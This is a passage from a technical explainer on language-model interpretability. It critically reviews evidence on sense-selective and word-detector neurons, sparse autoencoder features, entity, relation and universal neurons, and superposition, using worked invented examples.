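Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the neuron's average activations for the word's two senses, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within each sense. If a neuron averages 3 on savings banks and 1 on river banks, with a spread of 1, its index is 2. They called neurons above 2 "sense-selective" and neurons below 0.5 that were also more active than the median "sense-blind".

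In every layer of the three 12-layer models (GPT-2, BERT and ELECTRA), fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective. The highest figure reported for any model was 1.8%, in the first layer of Pythia-1B.

The thresholds may make sense-selective neurons look rarer than they are. If activations follow bell curves, a neuron with an index of 2 activates more strongly for a random sentence using its preferred sense than for one using the other sense about 92% of the time. Many useful neurons would fall below that threshold. Even a neuron just under 0.5, which counts as blind, activates more strongly for its preferred sense about 64% of the time. The index also measures selectivity for only one word at a time. If about 0.75% of neurons are selective for a typical word, the average neuron would be selective for about three of the 407 words, so the handling of meaning could be spread across many neurons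 rather than confined to a small group of specialists.

However, some neurons may have passed by chance. Each sense had about ten sentences on average, but some had as few as five. With five, a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on the sense would reach an index of 2 about 1.3% of the time, which is higher than the reported share of sense-selective neurons. With ten, the figure drops to about 0.03%.

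A test with simple classifiers, called probes, seemed to show a clear division between groups of neurons in GPT-2. Probes identified a word's sense correctly 91.1% of the time from the activations of sense-selective neurons, 68.9% from randomly chosen neurons, and 41.9% from sense-blind neurons. They identified the word itself about 85% of the time from each group.

An accuracy below 50% suggests a bias in the test. Ait Hou and Hwa trained each probe on all the sentences except one, then tested it on that one. If the two senses start out equally common, removing a sentence makes its sense the rarer one in the training set, so a probe that finds no useful signal will tend to predict the other sense, which is wrong. The 91.1% may also be too high if they used the same sentences to choose the neurons. The result for random neurons is more informative, because it shows that ordinary neurons together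 carry some information about meaning.

On Wikipedia sentences, the gap between sense-selective and sense-blind neurons was much smaller. Sense-selective neurons, defined this time as the top quarter, reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for all neurons together and 83.6% for sense-blind neurons. Some of that accuracy may come from guessing the most common sense, but neurons that don't appear to distinguish meanings individually may still do so as a group.

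### What happens when the neurons are removed

Ait Hou and Hwa also fixed groups of neurons at their average activations and measured the change in perplexity, or prediction error, on sentences using each sense of a word. In GPT-2, they tested 53 words, fixing 142 neurons at a time.

| Neurons removed | Change on sense A | Change on sense B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
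| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |

On average, the effect of removing selective neurons was 6.6 times more specific to one sense than the effect of removing blind ones, but most of that difference comes from sense B. For sense A, removing selective neurons raised perplexity by 0.55, while removing random neurons lowered it by 0.64, so the 0.55 rise is not clear evidence that the selective neurons matter for sense A.

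A separate measure gives more support. GPT-2 favoured words appropriate to the right sense in 73% of cases. Removing the selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while removing the blind ones lowered it by less than one point. All these effects are small, though, and the contrast seems to weaken in larger models. Removing selective neurons changed GPT-2's predictions three to five times as much as removing the other groups, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in the models with 12 and 13 billion parameters.

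### Telling a word detector from superposition

A neuron can be sense-blind without being a word detector. If it carries one feature for finance and another for rivers in superposition, and both activate it about equally, it will respond alike to both senses of "bank", so its selectivity index will be close to zero even though it represents two concepts. The index alone therefore cannot show whether a sense-blind neuron encodes word form or compressed concepts, though Ait Hou and Hwa treat such neurons as evidence of word form.

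Other words can. The table gives invented activations for four neurons, three of which are sense-blind for "bank".

| Neuron | Savings "bank" | River "bank" | "Lender" | "Riverside" | "Teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the word "bank" | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Detects finance | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Carries finance and rivers | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Detects nouns | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

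The passages for "lender" and "riverside" should not contain "bank", and the clue to the meaning should come before the target word. A neuron that fires on both words but not on "teapot" cannot be responding to the word "bank", so superposition becomes a much better explanation.

Ait Hou and Hwa looked for word detectors without using sense labels, by finding neurons that responded to a word consistently and more strongly than to other words. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these neurons were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective, compared with roughly 0.7–0.9% of all neurons. This suggests that many of them respond to the word itself, whatever its sense. But a neuron that responds to both finance and rivers could also respond consistently to "bank" and much less to most other words.

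They also estimated how many neurons a standard measure had wrongly flagged as polysemantic because of shared words. After correcting for word form, they reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 and 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a lower bound because they counted only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. By this estimate, about nine in ten flagged neurons still need another explanation.

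The signal for word form may also be less compact than the preprint suggests. For each of 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted a synonym's average activations from the word's, then found the main directions in these differences. Removing 20 of these directions, out of GPT-2's 3,072 dimensions, reduced the lexical contribution ratio from 0.65 to 0.41, and removing 50 reversed the advantage of a shared word over a shared meaning. But 62 differences can span at most 62 dimensions. If they tested the result on the same words, removing 50 directions would remove almost everything that separated each word from its synonym, whether or not there was a general signal for word form.

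### Sparse autoencoder features that blend senses

Sparse autoencoders are meant to turn polysemantic activations into features with one meaning each. Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether existing autoencoders for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M separate the senses of a word. For a typical word, 18–36% of the active features responded about equally to both senses. For GPT-2, an autoencoder with 128,000 features did no better than one with 32,000, so the overlap does not seem to be caused by having too few features.

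They classify these features as detectors of word form, but their main example contradicts this. Feature 5132 in GPT-2's layer 8 responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell", which have no form in common. It fired on 47.5% of all inputs, so it probably tracks something very common that has little to do with any of these words, like the noun detector in the table above. Its automatic label, about adjectives and adverbs that describe sound or scale, is clearly inadequate. A feature can respond equally to two senses of a word without detecting the word itself, so the 18–36% is an upper limit on the share of word detectors.

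Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used a simpler test. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences that shared a word, which had the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each pair, they checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both sentences. With a perfect autoencoder, it would be the same whenever the word's meaning was the same, and different otherwise.

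| Autoencoder for | Same top feature when the meaning is the same | Same top feature when the meanings differ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma2-2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the top feature gives almost no information about meaning in Pythia and Gemma. It gives some in GPT-2, but 62% of the pairs with different meanings still had the same top feature.

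That 62% is compatible with the lower figures from Ait Hou and Hwa because the two studies count different things. A word might activate 20 features, four of which respond to it in either sense. Ait Hou and Hwa would report that 20% are sense-blind. If one of those four is also the most active, the two senses would count as confused in the test by Minegishi and colleagues, even though the other 16 features may distinguish them. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature sometimes reflects something other than the word's meaning, and suggest comparing the whole set of features.

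The dictionary definitions also affect the result. In the data, an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth count as the same meaning. An autoencoder that used separate features for clearings and gaps would score lower for making a reasonable distinction.

Minegishi and colleagues likewise found that larger dictionaries helped only up to a point. In their autoencoders for GPT-2, accuracy rose from 60.1% with about 6,000 features to 66.7% with about 49,000, but was slightly lower with twice that many. The autoencoders were better at separating different meanings from around the sixth layer onward.

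Within a single layer, features from the attention block were better at separating different meanings of the same word than features from the feed-forward block. That makes sense, because attention brings in information from the surrounding words. However, an autoencoder that chose features at random would almost always give two uses of a word different features, whether or not their meanings differed. The attention features were also less consistent when the meaning stayed the same, so part of their advantage may come from instability.

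### Does a word detector generalise?

A neuron that detects the word "bank" will fire on it even in sentences that were not in the training data. In that limited sense it generalises, unlike a neuron that fires only on copies of one training document. But it does not fire on other words for the same thing, so if the model learns something about banks through this neuron, the neuron won't help it apply that knowledge to lenders.

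Word detectors are still useful. A model has to recognise a word before it can work out which meaning applies, and Ait Hou and Hwa accept that sense-blind neurons probably represent words at this stage. Some tasks, such as spelling and rhyme, depend on the word rather than its meaning.

Neurons that fire in many contexts make a model harder to edit. Ait Hou and Hwa used the editing method ROME to change GPT-2's predictions for one sense of a word without affecting the other. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised ROME's selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically significant improvement. Rizwan and colleagues also found that edits to a model's knowledge affected its responses to prompts that shared words with the edited prompt.

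A word detector can also contribute to memorisation. If a model has stored a sentence from a bank's terms and conditions, the neuron for "bank" may help it recognise the opening and reproduce the rest, even though the neuron also fires on the word in thousands of unrelated sentences. Firing on new text would show that the neuron is not specific to that passage, but the model may still need it to reproduce the passage.

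## Testing whether one concept explains different words

A neuron that fires on "bank", "lender" and "mortgage" may not represent a single concept. To find out, an investigator should first name the concept, then check whether it predicts the neuron's response to text that wasn't used to choose the concept.

### The concept-prediction test

The test has four steps:

1. Write down the proposed concept and the activation above which the neuron counts as firing.
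2. List new words and situations that should activate the neuron if the concept is right, and near misses that should not.
3. Find or write passages for both lists, using text from outside the model's training data where possible.
4. Count how many predicted triggers activate the neuron. Then take a large sample of ordinary text and count how often the neuron fires on something the concept doesn't cover.

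AISafety.info uses the cat-and-car neuron to show how a proposed concept can fail. One possible concept is sleekness, but then snakes and ferrets should also activate the neuron. When researchers generated images that activated it strongly, they found only cats and cars. According to *Zoom In*, the images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars.

This is evidence against sleekness as the shared concept, but it doesn't show that cats and cars have nothing in common. Cammarata's V shape gives no basis for predicting the response to ferrets, and images generated to produce the strongest response could easily miss a weaker trigger such as the pool table. Investigators who replace a failed concept need new examples to test the replacement, because they used the old ones to choose it.

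### An invented example

Suppose a neuron fires on "referee", "magistrate" and "exam marker". One explanation is that it represents people who judge others by fixed rules. The main rival explanation is that it represents separate features for sport, law and education. The investigator sets the threshold so that the neuron fires on 500 of every million ordinary tokens (an invented figure), then tests it on new passages.

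| Kind of passage | Examples | Passages tested | Neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar roles in familiar settings | "linesman", "county judge" | 100 | 92 |
| Similar roles in new settings | "customs inspector", "diamond grader" | 100 | 71 |
| Other words from familiar settings | "striker", "barrister", "pupil" | 100 | 9 |
| Other people with authority | "general", "landlord" | 100 | 22 |

The neuron fires on customs inspectors but not on strikers or barristers. We would expect the opposite if it had separate features for sport, law and education, so the single concept is the better explanation. The 22 passages about generals and landlords suggest that the neuron also responds somewhat to authority in general.

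Different firing patterns could produce the 71. If those 100 passages use ten different words, ten times each, the neuron might fire about seven times in ten on every word, or it might fire almost every time on seven of the words and almost never on the other three. In the second case, the concept is probably too broad. The number of different words matters more here than the number of passages.

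The investigator then reads the 500 places where the neuron fires in a million tokens of ordinary text. The concept fits 300 of them. Another 140 are chemical formulas, which suggests that the neuron also carries an unrelated feature. The lists of triggers and near misses could not have revealed this, because nobody would have thought to include a chemical formula.

### Neurons for a single person or place

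*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay et al., 2026) gives the strongest recent evidence that one neuron can respond to the same thing under different names. The researchers looked for "entity cells", neurons that each represent one person, place or other named thing. The term comes from the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

They chose 200 popular entities and gave language models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded each feed-forward neuron's activation at the last token of the name and standardised it against 399 general prompts. Each neuron then received a score for each entity:

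$$S = \frac{\mu^2}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the neuron's average standardised activation across the prompts about the entity, and $s$ is the standard deviation. A neuron with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 200. One with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 9 scores only 100, because its response depends more on the rest of the prompt. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate for that entity.

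In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. The score may favour early layers because the model has had fewer layers in which to mix "The origin of" into the representation of the name. The researchers report using only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can also score highly by chance. A neuron with an average activation of just 3 would score 900 if its two activations had a standard deviation of 0.01. The model has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons, so some will have two activations that close by chance.

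The ranking therefore needs support from experiments that change the neurons. In one, Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of the Obama neuron by −3. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is normal and 0 is roughly the model's recall for an unfamiliar name. Recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump was 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a similar test.

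Yona and colleagues conclude that the neurons are necessary for recall, but multiplying a neuron's output by −3 reverses and triples that output rather than just removing it. This could disrupt recall even if the model would recall well enough without the neuron.

A second experiment tested whether one neuron could stand in for a missing name. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average representation of an entity. They then set a single neuron to a value based on its response to the real name. They used 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, and counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. The success rate was 63.3% with the named entity's neuron, compared with 1.8% with either the average representation alone or another entity's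 neuron.

This gap is hard to explain unless the neurons carry information about particular entities. The 63.3% is probably too high, though, because the researchers chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, and the largest strength moved the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the real name would.

To test whether the neurons respond to entities or to words, they repeated the search with different forms of a name. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. The short and full forms of "FBI" also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. The "FBI" and "Paris" results are more convincing, because a misspelling usually keeps part of the original word. But these are only three of the 200 entities.

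The full list of neurons gives some reason for caution. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the activation at that word. A neuron that detected only the word "Madrid" would give the same result for the first pair. However, Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons, so the last word can't be the whole explanation.

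Better near misses would help to settle this. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) points out that "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle, so a neuron for Barack Obama should not respond equally to passages about Michelle. It also notes that the Māori All Blacks and New Zealand Maori Rugby are the same team, so a neuron for that team should respond to both names. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) provides 601 pairs that each link the usual name of a person or thing to an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname, in both Devanagari and Latin script. An investigator could use these pairs to change the words and the script together.

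The results are also much weaker in other families of models.

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of those, passed the replacement test | Same top neuron for different forms of a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | Most forms, for the three names tested |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

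The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, so the extra training changed little. Qwen3-8B also had candidate entity neurons in its early layers, but the experiments gave less consistent results. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have entity neurons, but we can't assume that other models recognise entities the same way.

### Neurons for a relation

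In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to one relation across many entities, such as that between a company and its chief executive. They studied 12 relations in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They counted the outputs of all three weight matrices in the feed-forward block as neurons, so some of their units are not neurons in the sense used here.

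For each relation, the researchers selected the 3,000 neurons (out of about 836,000 in the smaller model, by their definition) whose activations best distinguished prompts about it from prompts about other relations. They then set all 3,000 to zero and asked about 50 facts that they had not used in the selection. Accuracy fell for most relations, while doing the same to 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

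The new facts involved different entities, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to the relation itself. But the new questions followed the same templates, and every question about a chief executive includes a company's name. Neurons that detected the word "CEO", or companies in general, could produce the same result. The researchers did find that neurons for the chief-executive relation overlapped with those for the concept of a company.

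Translation is a better test. Liu and colleagues translated the questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, then removed the neurons they had selected with English prompts. Accuracy fell in nearly every language, which would be unlikely if the neurons detected only English words. However, many company names stay the same in translation, and the model often did poorly in Chinese and Japanese even before the neurons were removed.

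Relations also share neurons. The groups for a person's occupation and an athlete's playing position share 297 neurons, whereas two random groups of 3,000 would share about 11. The groups for mothers and fathers share 2,053, but those prompts were often about the same people.

Removing the neurons for one relation can also affect a less similar one. When Liu and colleagues removed the neurons linked to a star's constellation, both models got worse at naming the continent where a landmark stands. They suggest this is because both relations involve location. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested on other relations. If it is right, removing the same neurons should also make the models worse at saying where a company has its headquarters. The researchers removed 3,000 neurons at once, so the result doesn't show that any one neuron serves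 both relations.

Removing neurons sometimes improved accuracy. In the smaller model, removing the neurons for any one of five other relations improved answers to questions about people's mothers. We would expect this if features in superposition interfere with each other, but the experiment doesn't establish that superposition was the cause.

### Why an entity neuron counts on both sides

A model cannot work out whom Barack Obama married from his name, so it has to memorise the answer. Experiments by Yona and colleagues suggest that the Obama neuron helps to retrieve it. But if the neuron also responds to misspellings and translations of the name, it generalises over wording. The model can then use a fact it learned from text with one form of the name to answer a question that uses another.

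A model can memorise facts about an entity with fewer links if the entity's names share one neuron. Suppose an entity has five names and the model stores 20 facts about it. Linking every name directly to every fact would take 100 links, while linking the names to one neuron and that neuron to the facts takes 25. A new fact then needs one new link instead of five.

The model also has to memorise many of the names, because it can't use a general rule to work out that the Māori All Blacks and New Zealand Maori Rugby are the same team. A neuron could therefore pass the concept-prediction test because the model has memorised a list of aliases. Testing on new articles would not reveal this, since they mostly use familiar names. A misspelling that the model has never seen is a better test of whether it generalises.

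Relation neurons may help a model recognise that a question asks for a chief executive, whichever company it names, but the model still has to memorise who runs each company. Liu and colleagues found that facts the model could still recall without these neurons tended to appear more often in Dolma, a public collection of training text, and they suggest that the model had memorised those facts more robustly. The difference in frequency was statistically significant only in the larger model, and Dolma is a stand-in for Llama 2's training data, which is not public.

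Google DeepMind found that how much removing a neuron damaged one fact about Michael Jordan was unrelated to how much it damaged others. This seems to conflict with the entity neurons, but both results could be right, because a neuron in an early layer might identify the person and later neurons might each help to supply different facts. The two studies also used different models. Yona and colleagues used only two questions per entity in their large-scale tests, so they didn't show that one neuron gives access to everything the model knows about someone.

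### Concepts shared between languages and images

The clearest cases of one concept covering very different inputs are directions in a model's activations rather than single neurons. Researchers found these directions with sparse autoencoders and similar tools. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They took the activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, halfway through the model.

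Anthropic reports that one feature fires on discussions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages, and on pictures of the bridge. A picture without a caption contains no words, so a shared word form can't explain the response to it. The autoencoder was trained only on text, but Claude can process images, so the model had already connected pictures of the bridge with text about it. Other features respond both to examples of an idea and to abstract discussion of it, such as code with a security flaw and an explanation of security flaws.

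To check what else activated these features, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each description matched the text on which the feature fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They chose features with simple meanings, so the results are not typical of all 34 million features.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticises even the bridge feature, objecting that most of its activations have nothing to do with the bridge and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. The sample of ordinary text revealed the same problem in the invented example. How serious the problem is depends on whether the unrelated activations are strong enough to affect the model.

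In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used related tools to trace how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active. These activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

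*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different proportions of English and found representations shared across languages even when no language was dominant. These shared representations therefore don't depend on models translating everything into English internally because it dominates their training data. Changing a small number of language features in the final layers was enough to change the language of the output.

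A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), places most of this sharing across languages in the middle layers. But *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found many features that respond to only one language, mostly in middle to late layers. These features could identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task. An investigator therefore can't assume that a middle-layer feature represents a concept in every language.

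A model can have a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge without having a neuron for it, since the feature's direction may involve hundreds of neurons. But translations, and images if the model accepts them, are just as useful for testing a single neuron as for testing a feature.

### Neurons that recur in retrained models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 Medium models trained on the same data from different starting weights. For each neuron in one model, it found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most closely with it over 100 million tokens.

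With so many neurons to choose from, some correlation will occur by chance. To set a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues also found each neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of the other copy's neurons. They called a neuron "universal" if its best correlation with a real neuron exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, on average across the other copies. Of 98,304 neurons, 1,253 qualified, or about 1.3%. In GPT-2 Small, 4.2% qualified.

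Recurrence is good evidence that a response is not an accident, but it doesn't show that the neuron represents a meaning. The most common kind of universal neuron fired on one particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens beginning with it. Other universal neurons responded to subjects, such as medicine or places in Canada.

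Two matched neurons may also agree only in part. If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.7, about half the variance in its activations remains unexplained. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that near-duplicate neurons within one model might share a common feature but carry different rare ones. *Zoom In* points out that a fur detector and a dog-body detector would often fire together, even though they represent different things. Testing both neurons on the same triggers and near misses would show whether one concept explains them both.

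A neuron with no match in other copies of the model may still carry general features, because each copy could spread the same features across its neurons differently.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% at three-quarters, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage remained so at the next. Removing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than removing all the others. This is surprising, since the others make up about 94% of the total, and it needs confirmation. The effect was largest in the first layer, and Gurnee and colleagues found most of their word detectors in the first two layers. So universal neurons may matter more because they recognise words than because they represent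 broad concepts.

Finding a similar neuron in several copies of a model doesn't rule out memorisation, because all the copies learned from the same text. If a software licence appears thousands of times in that text, several copies might memorise it and develop similar neurons for it. To rule this out, researchers would have to retrain the model without the licence and see whether the neuron still appeared.

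## Separating unrelated features that share a neuron

If every proposed concept fails, the neuron may carry several unrelated features. The investigator must then work out what they are and whether later layers could tell them apart. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined such neurons and reported what they believe to be the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. They searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to any of more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and two-word phrases.

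### Finding neurons with sparse probes

The search used sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to at most $k$ neurons from a layer. A sparse probe calculates

$$s = b + \sum_{i \in K} w_i a_i$$

where $K$ is the set of chosen neurons, $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ come from labelled examples. The probe predicts that the feature is present when $s$ is positive. With $k = 1$, this amounts to setting a threshold for a single neuron.

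If a probe needs several neurons, the feature may be in superposition, or it may combine simpler features that each have their own neuron. For example, a model could represent living female footballers with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. A three-neuron probe would then beat any one-neuron probe, even though no neuron carried unrelated features. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator has to check what else the neurons fire on.

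Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different together than apart. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it and 8,000 that ended with only one of its words in place, such as "social media" or "national security" for "social security". Many individual neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly.

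On a wider range of text, however, these neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe". The probe did not reveal this because every test passage contained at least one word from the target phrase, so a neuron could pass without being tested on any German words.

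### How three neurons can identify one phrase

Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that fired on "social security" and mostly did not fire when only one of the two words was present. Each neuron also fired on many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But when they added the three activations, the sum was higher for "social security" than for nearly every other combination of tokens in their text.

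The invented activations below show how this can work.

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| "prime factors" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "credit card" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "side effects" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "social media" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "national security" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Any threshold on neuron A that detects "social security" also detects "prime factors", which activates the neuron more strongly. Neurons B and C have the same problem with other phrases. But a threshold of 4.5 on the sum of the three neurons' activations easily separates "social security" from the other phrases, because the neurons don't share their other triggers.

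With enough phrases, some will activate more than one of the neurons by chance. Suppose each neuron fires at strength 3 on a random 1% of 100,000 other phrases. About 30 phrases will activate at least two of the three neurons, and their sums will equal or exceed the sum for "social security". With five neurons, "social security" has a sum of 10, so another phrase must activate at least four of them to match it. The expected number of such phrases is about 0.005. Gurnee and colleagues likewise suspect that models use more neurons for each phrase than a probe needs to detect it.

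Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing a neuron because only one can end at any given point in a text, so the neuron never responds to two of them at once.

This is strong evidence that the layer contains a usable signal for the phrase. Individual neurons also detected phrases better than random mixtures of neurons, which suggests that the model aligns its representations of phrases with individual neurons. However, the researchers did the adding themselves, so the result shows that later layers could recover "social security" this way, but not whether they do.

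### A neuron for French

Other neurons in the same models seem to represent only one feature each. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that represent a particular language by averaging each neuron's activation over passages from European Parliament proceedings. They then checked the candidates token by token, since a neuron for French nouns could also have a high average on French passages.

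One neuron was active on French and almost nothing else. In the smallest model, setting such a neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French passages by 8% on average and barely changed it on other languages. In the largest model, setting one to zero raised the error by only 0.2%. The largest model has over 40 times as many neurons, so other neurons may carry much of the same information.

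French may have its own neuron because knowing that a passage is in French helps the model predict nearly every word, so interference from another feature would worsen many predictions. French text can also be about almost any subject, so it would often overlap with a feature that shared its neuron. If the neuron also responded to legal text, for example, a French court judgment would activate it for both reasons.

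Even this neuron fired on French names in English text, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that proving a neuron has only one feature is extremely difficult. A rare second feature might not appear even in a large random sample. They recommend reading the examples that activate the neuron most strongly in datasets that should contain very little French.

Another of their neurons identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples to affect the score. The section headings suggested that the neuron responded to a broader concept, headings of all kinds, whereas the German words had suggested an unrelated feature.

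### Is a phrase detector a form of memorisation?

No rule makes "social security" a set phrase but not "social kettle", so a model has to learn the phrase from examples. In that sense it memorises the phrase, as people memorise vocabulary. But recognising the phrase helps the model predict what comes next in many texts outside its training data, whereas memorising a passage from a single document helps only when someone copies or quotes that passage.

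Counting how often the words appear in the training data is not enough to distinguish the two. Suppose "social security" and a paragraph from a company's privacy policy each appear 10,000 times. The phrase might come from 9,000 unrelated documents, while all 10,000 copies of the paragraph come from one original. Grouping near-duplicates would reduce the paragraph to a single source and leave thousands for the phrase.

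The words around a phrase also help distinguish generalisation from memorisation. "Social security" can follow almost anything, and "number", "benefits" or "fraud" might come next. Gurnee and colleagues chose only pairs in which neither word predicted the other more than 30% of the time, so their phrase neurons were not just completing fixed strings. But a predictable ending doesn't prove that a model is reciting a passage. "COVID-" is almost always followed by "19", and that completion is useful in any new article about the disease. It matters more whether the whole string appears in many independent settings.

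Like the entity neurons described earlier, a neuron that detects a phrase can also help store a fact. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a detector for "Eiffel Tower" might add the information that the tower is in Paris.

### Decomposing activations with a sparse autoencoder

Adding up three neurons works only if the investigator already has a phrase in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead searches for features without needing labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that this might succeed because superposition works well only if few features are active at once, so a few directions should be enough to rebuild each list of activations.

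In the standard design, an encoder turns a layer's activations $x$ into feature strengths $f$, and a decoder turns those strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

The encoder weights $W_e$ determine when each feature is active. Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 in activation space, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are adjustable constants. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training minimises the average of

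$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which encourages the SAE to use few of them at a time.

The first four phrases in the table above show why the penalty matters, because they need four features but involve only three neurons. Three of the features could lie along the neuron axes, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and "social security" could have the direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Two combinations of features would then rebuild the activations for "social security", (2, 2, 2), exactly. One uses the three axis features at strength 2, for a penalty of $6\lambda$. The other uses the "social security" feature alone at strength 3.46, and training favours it because its penalty is lower, at $3.46\lambda$.

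The encoder can do this with simple sums. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the activations of the three neurons, then

$$f_{\text{social security}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.15(a + b + c) - 3.46)$$

$$f_{\text{prime factors}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 0.5b - 0.5c)$$

These give about 3.46 and 0 for "social security", and 0 and 3 for "prime factors". Neuron A fires on both phrases, but the SAE can use the other two neurons to assign them to separate features.

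### What Anthropic found in 512 neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion sets of activations and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

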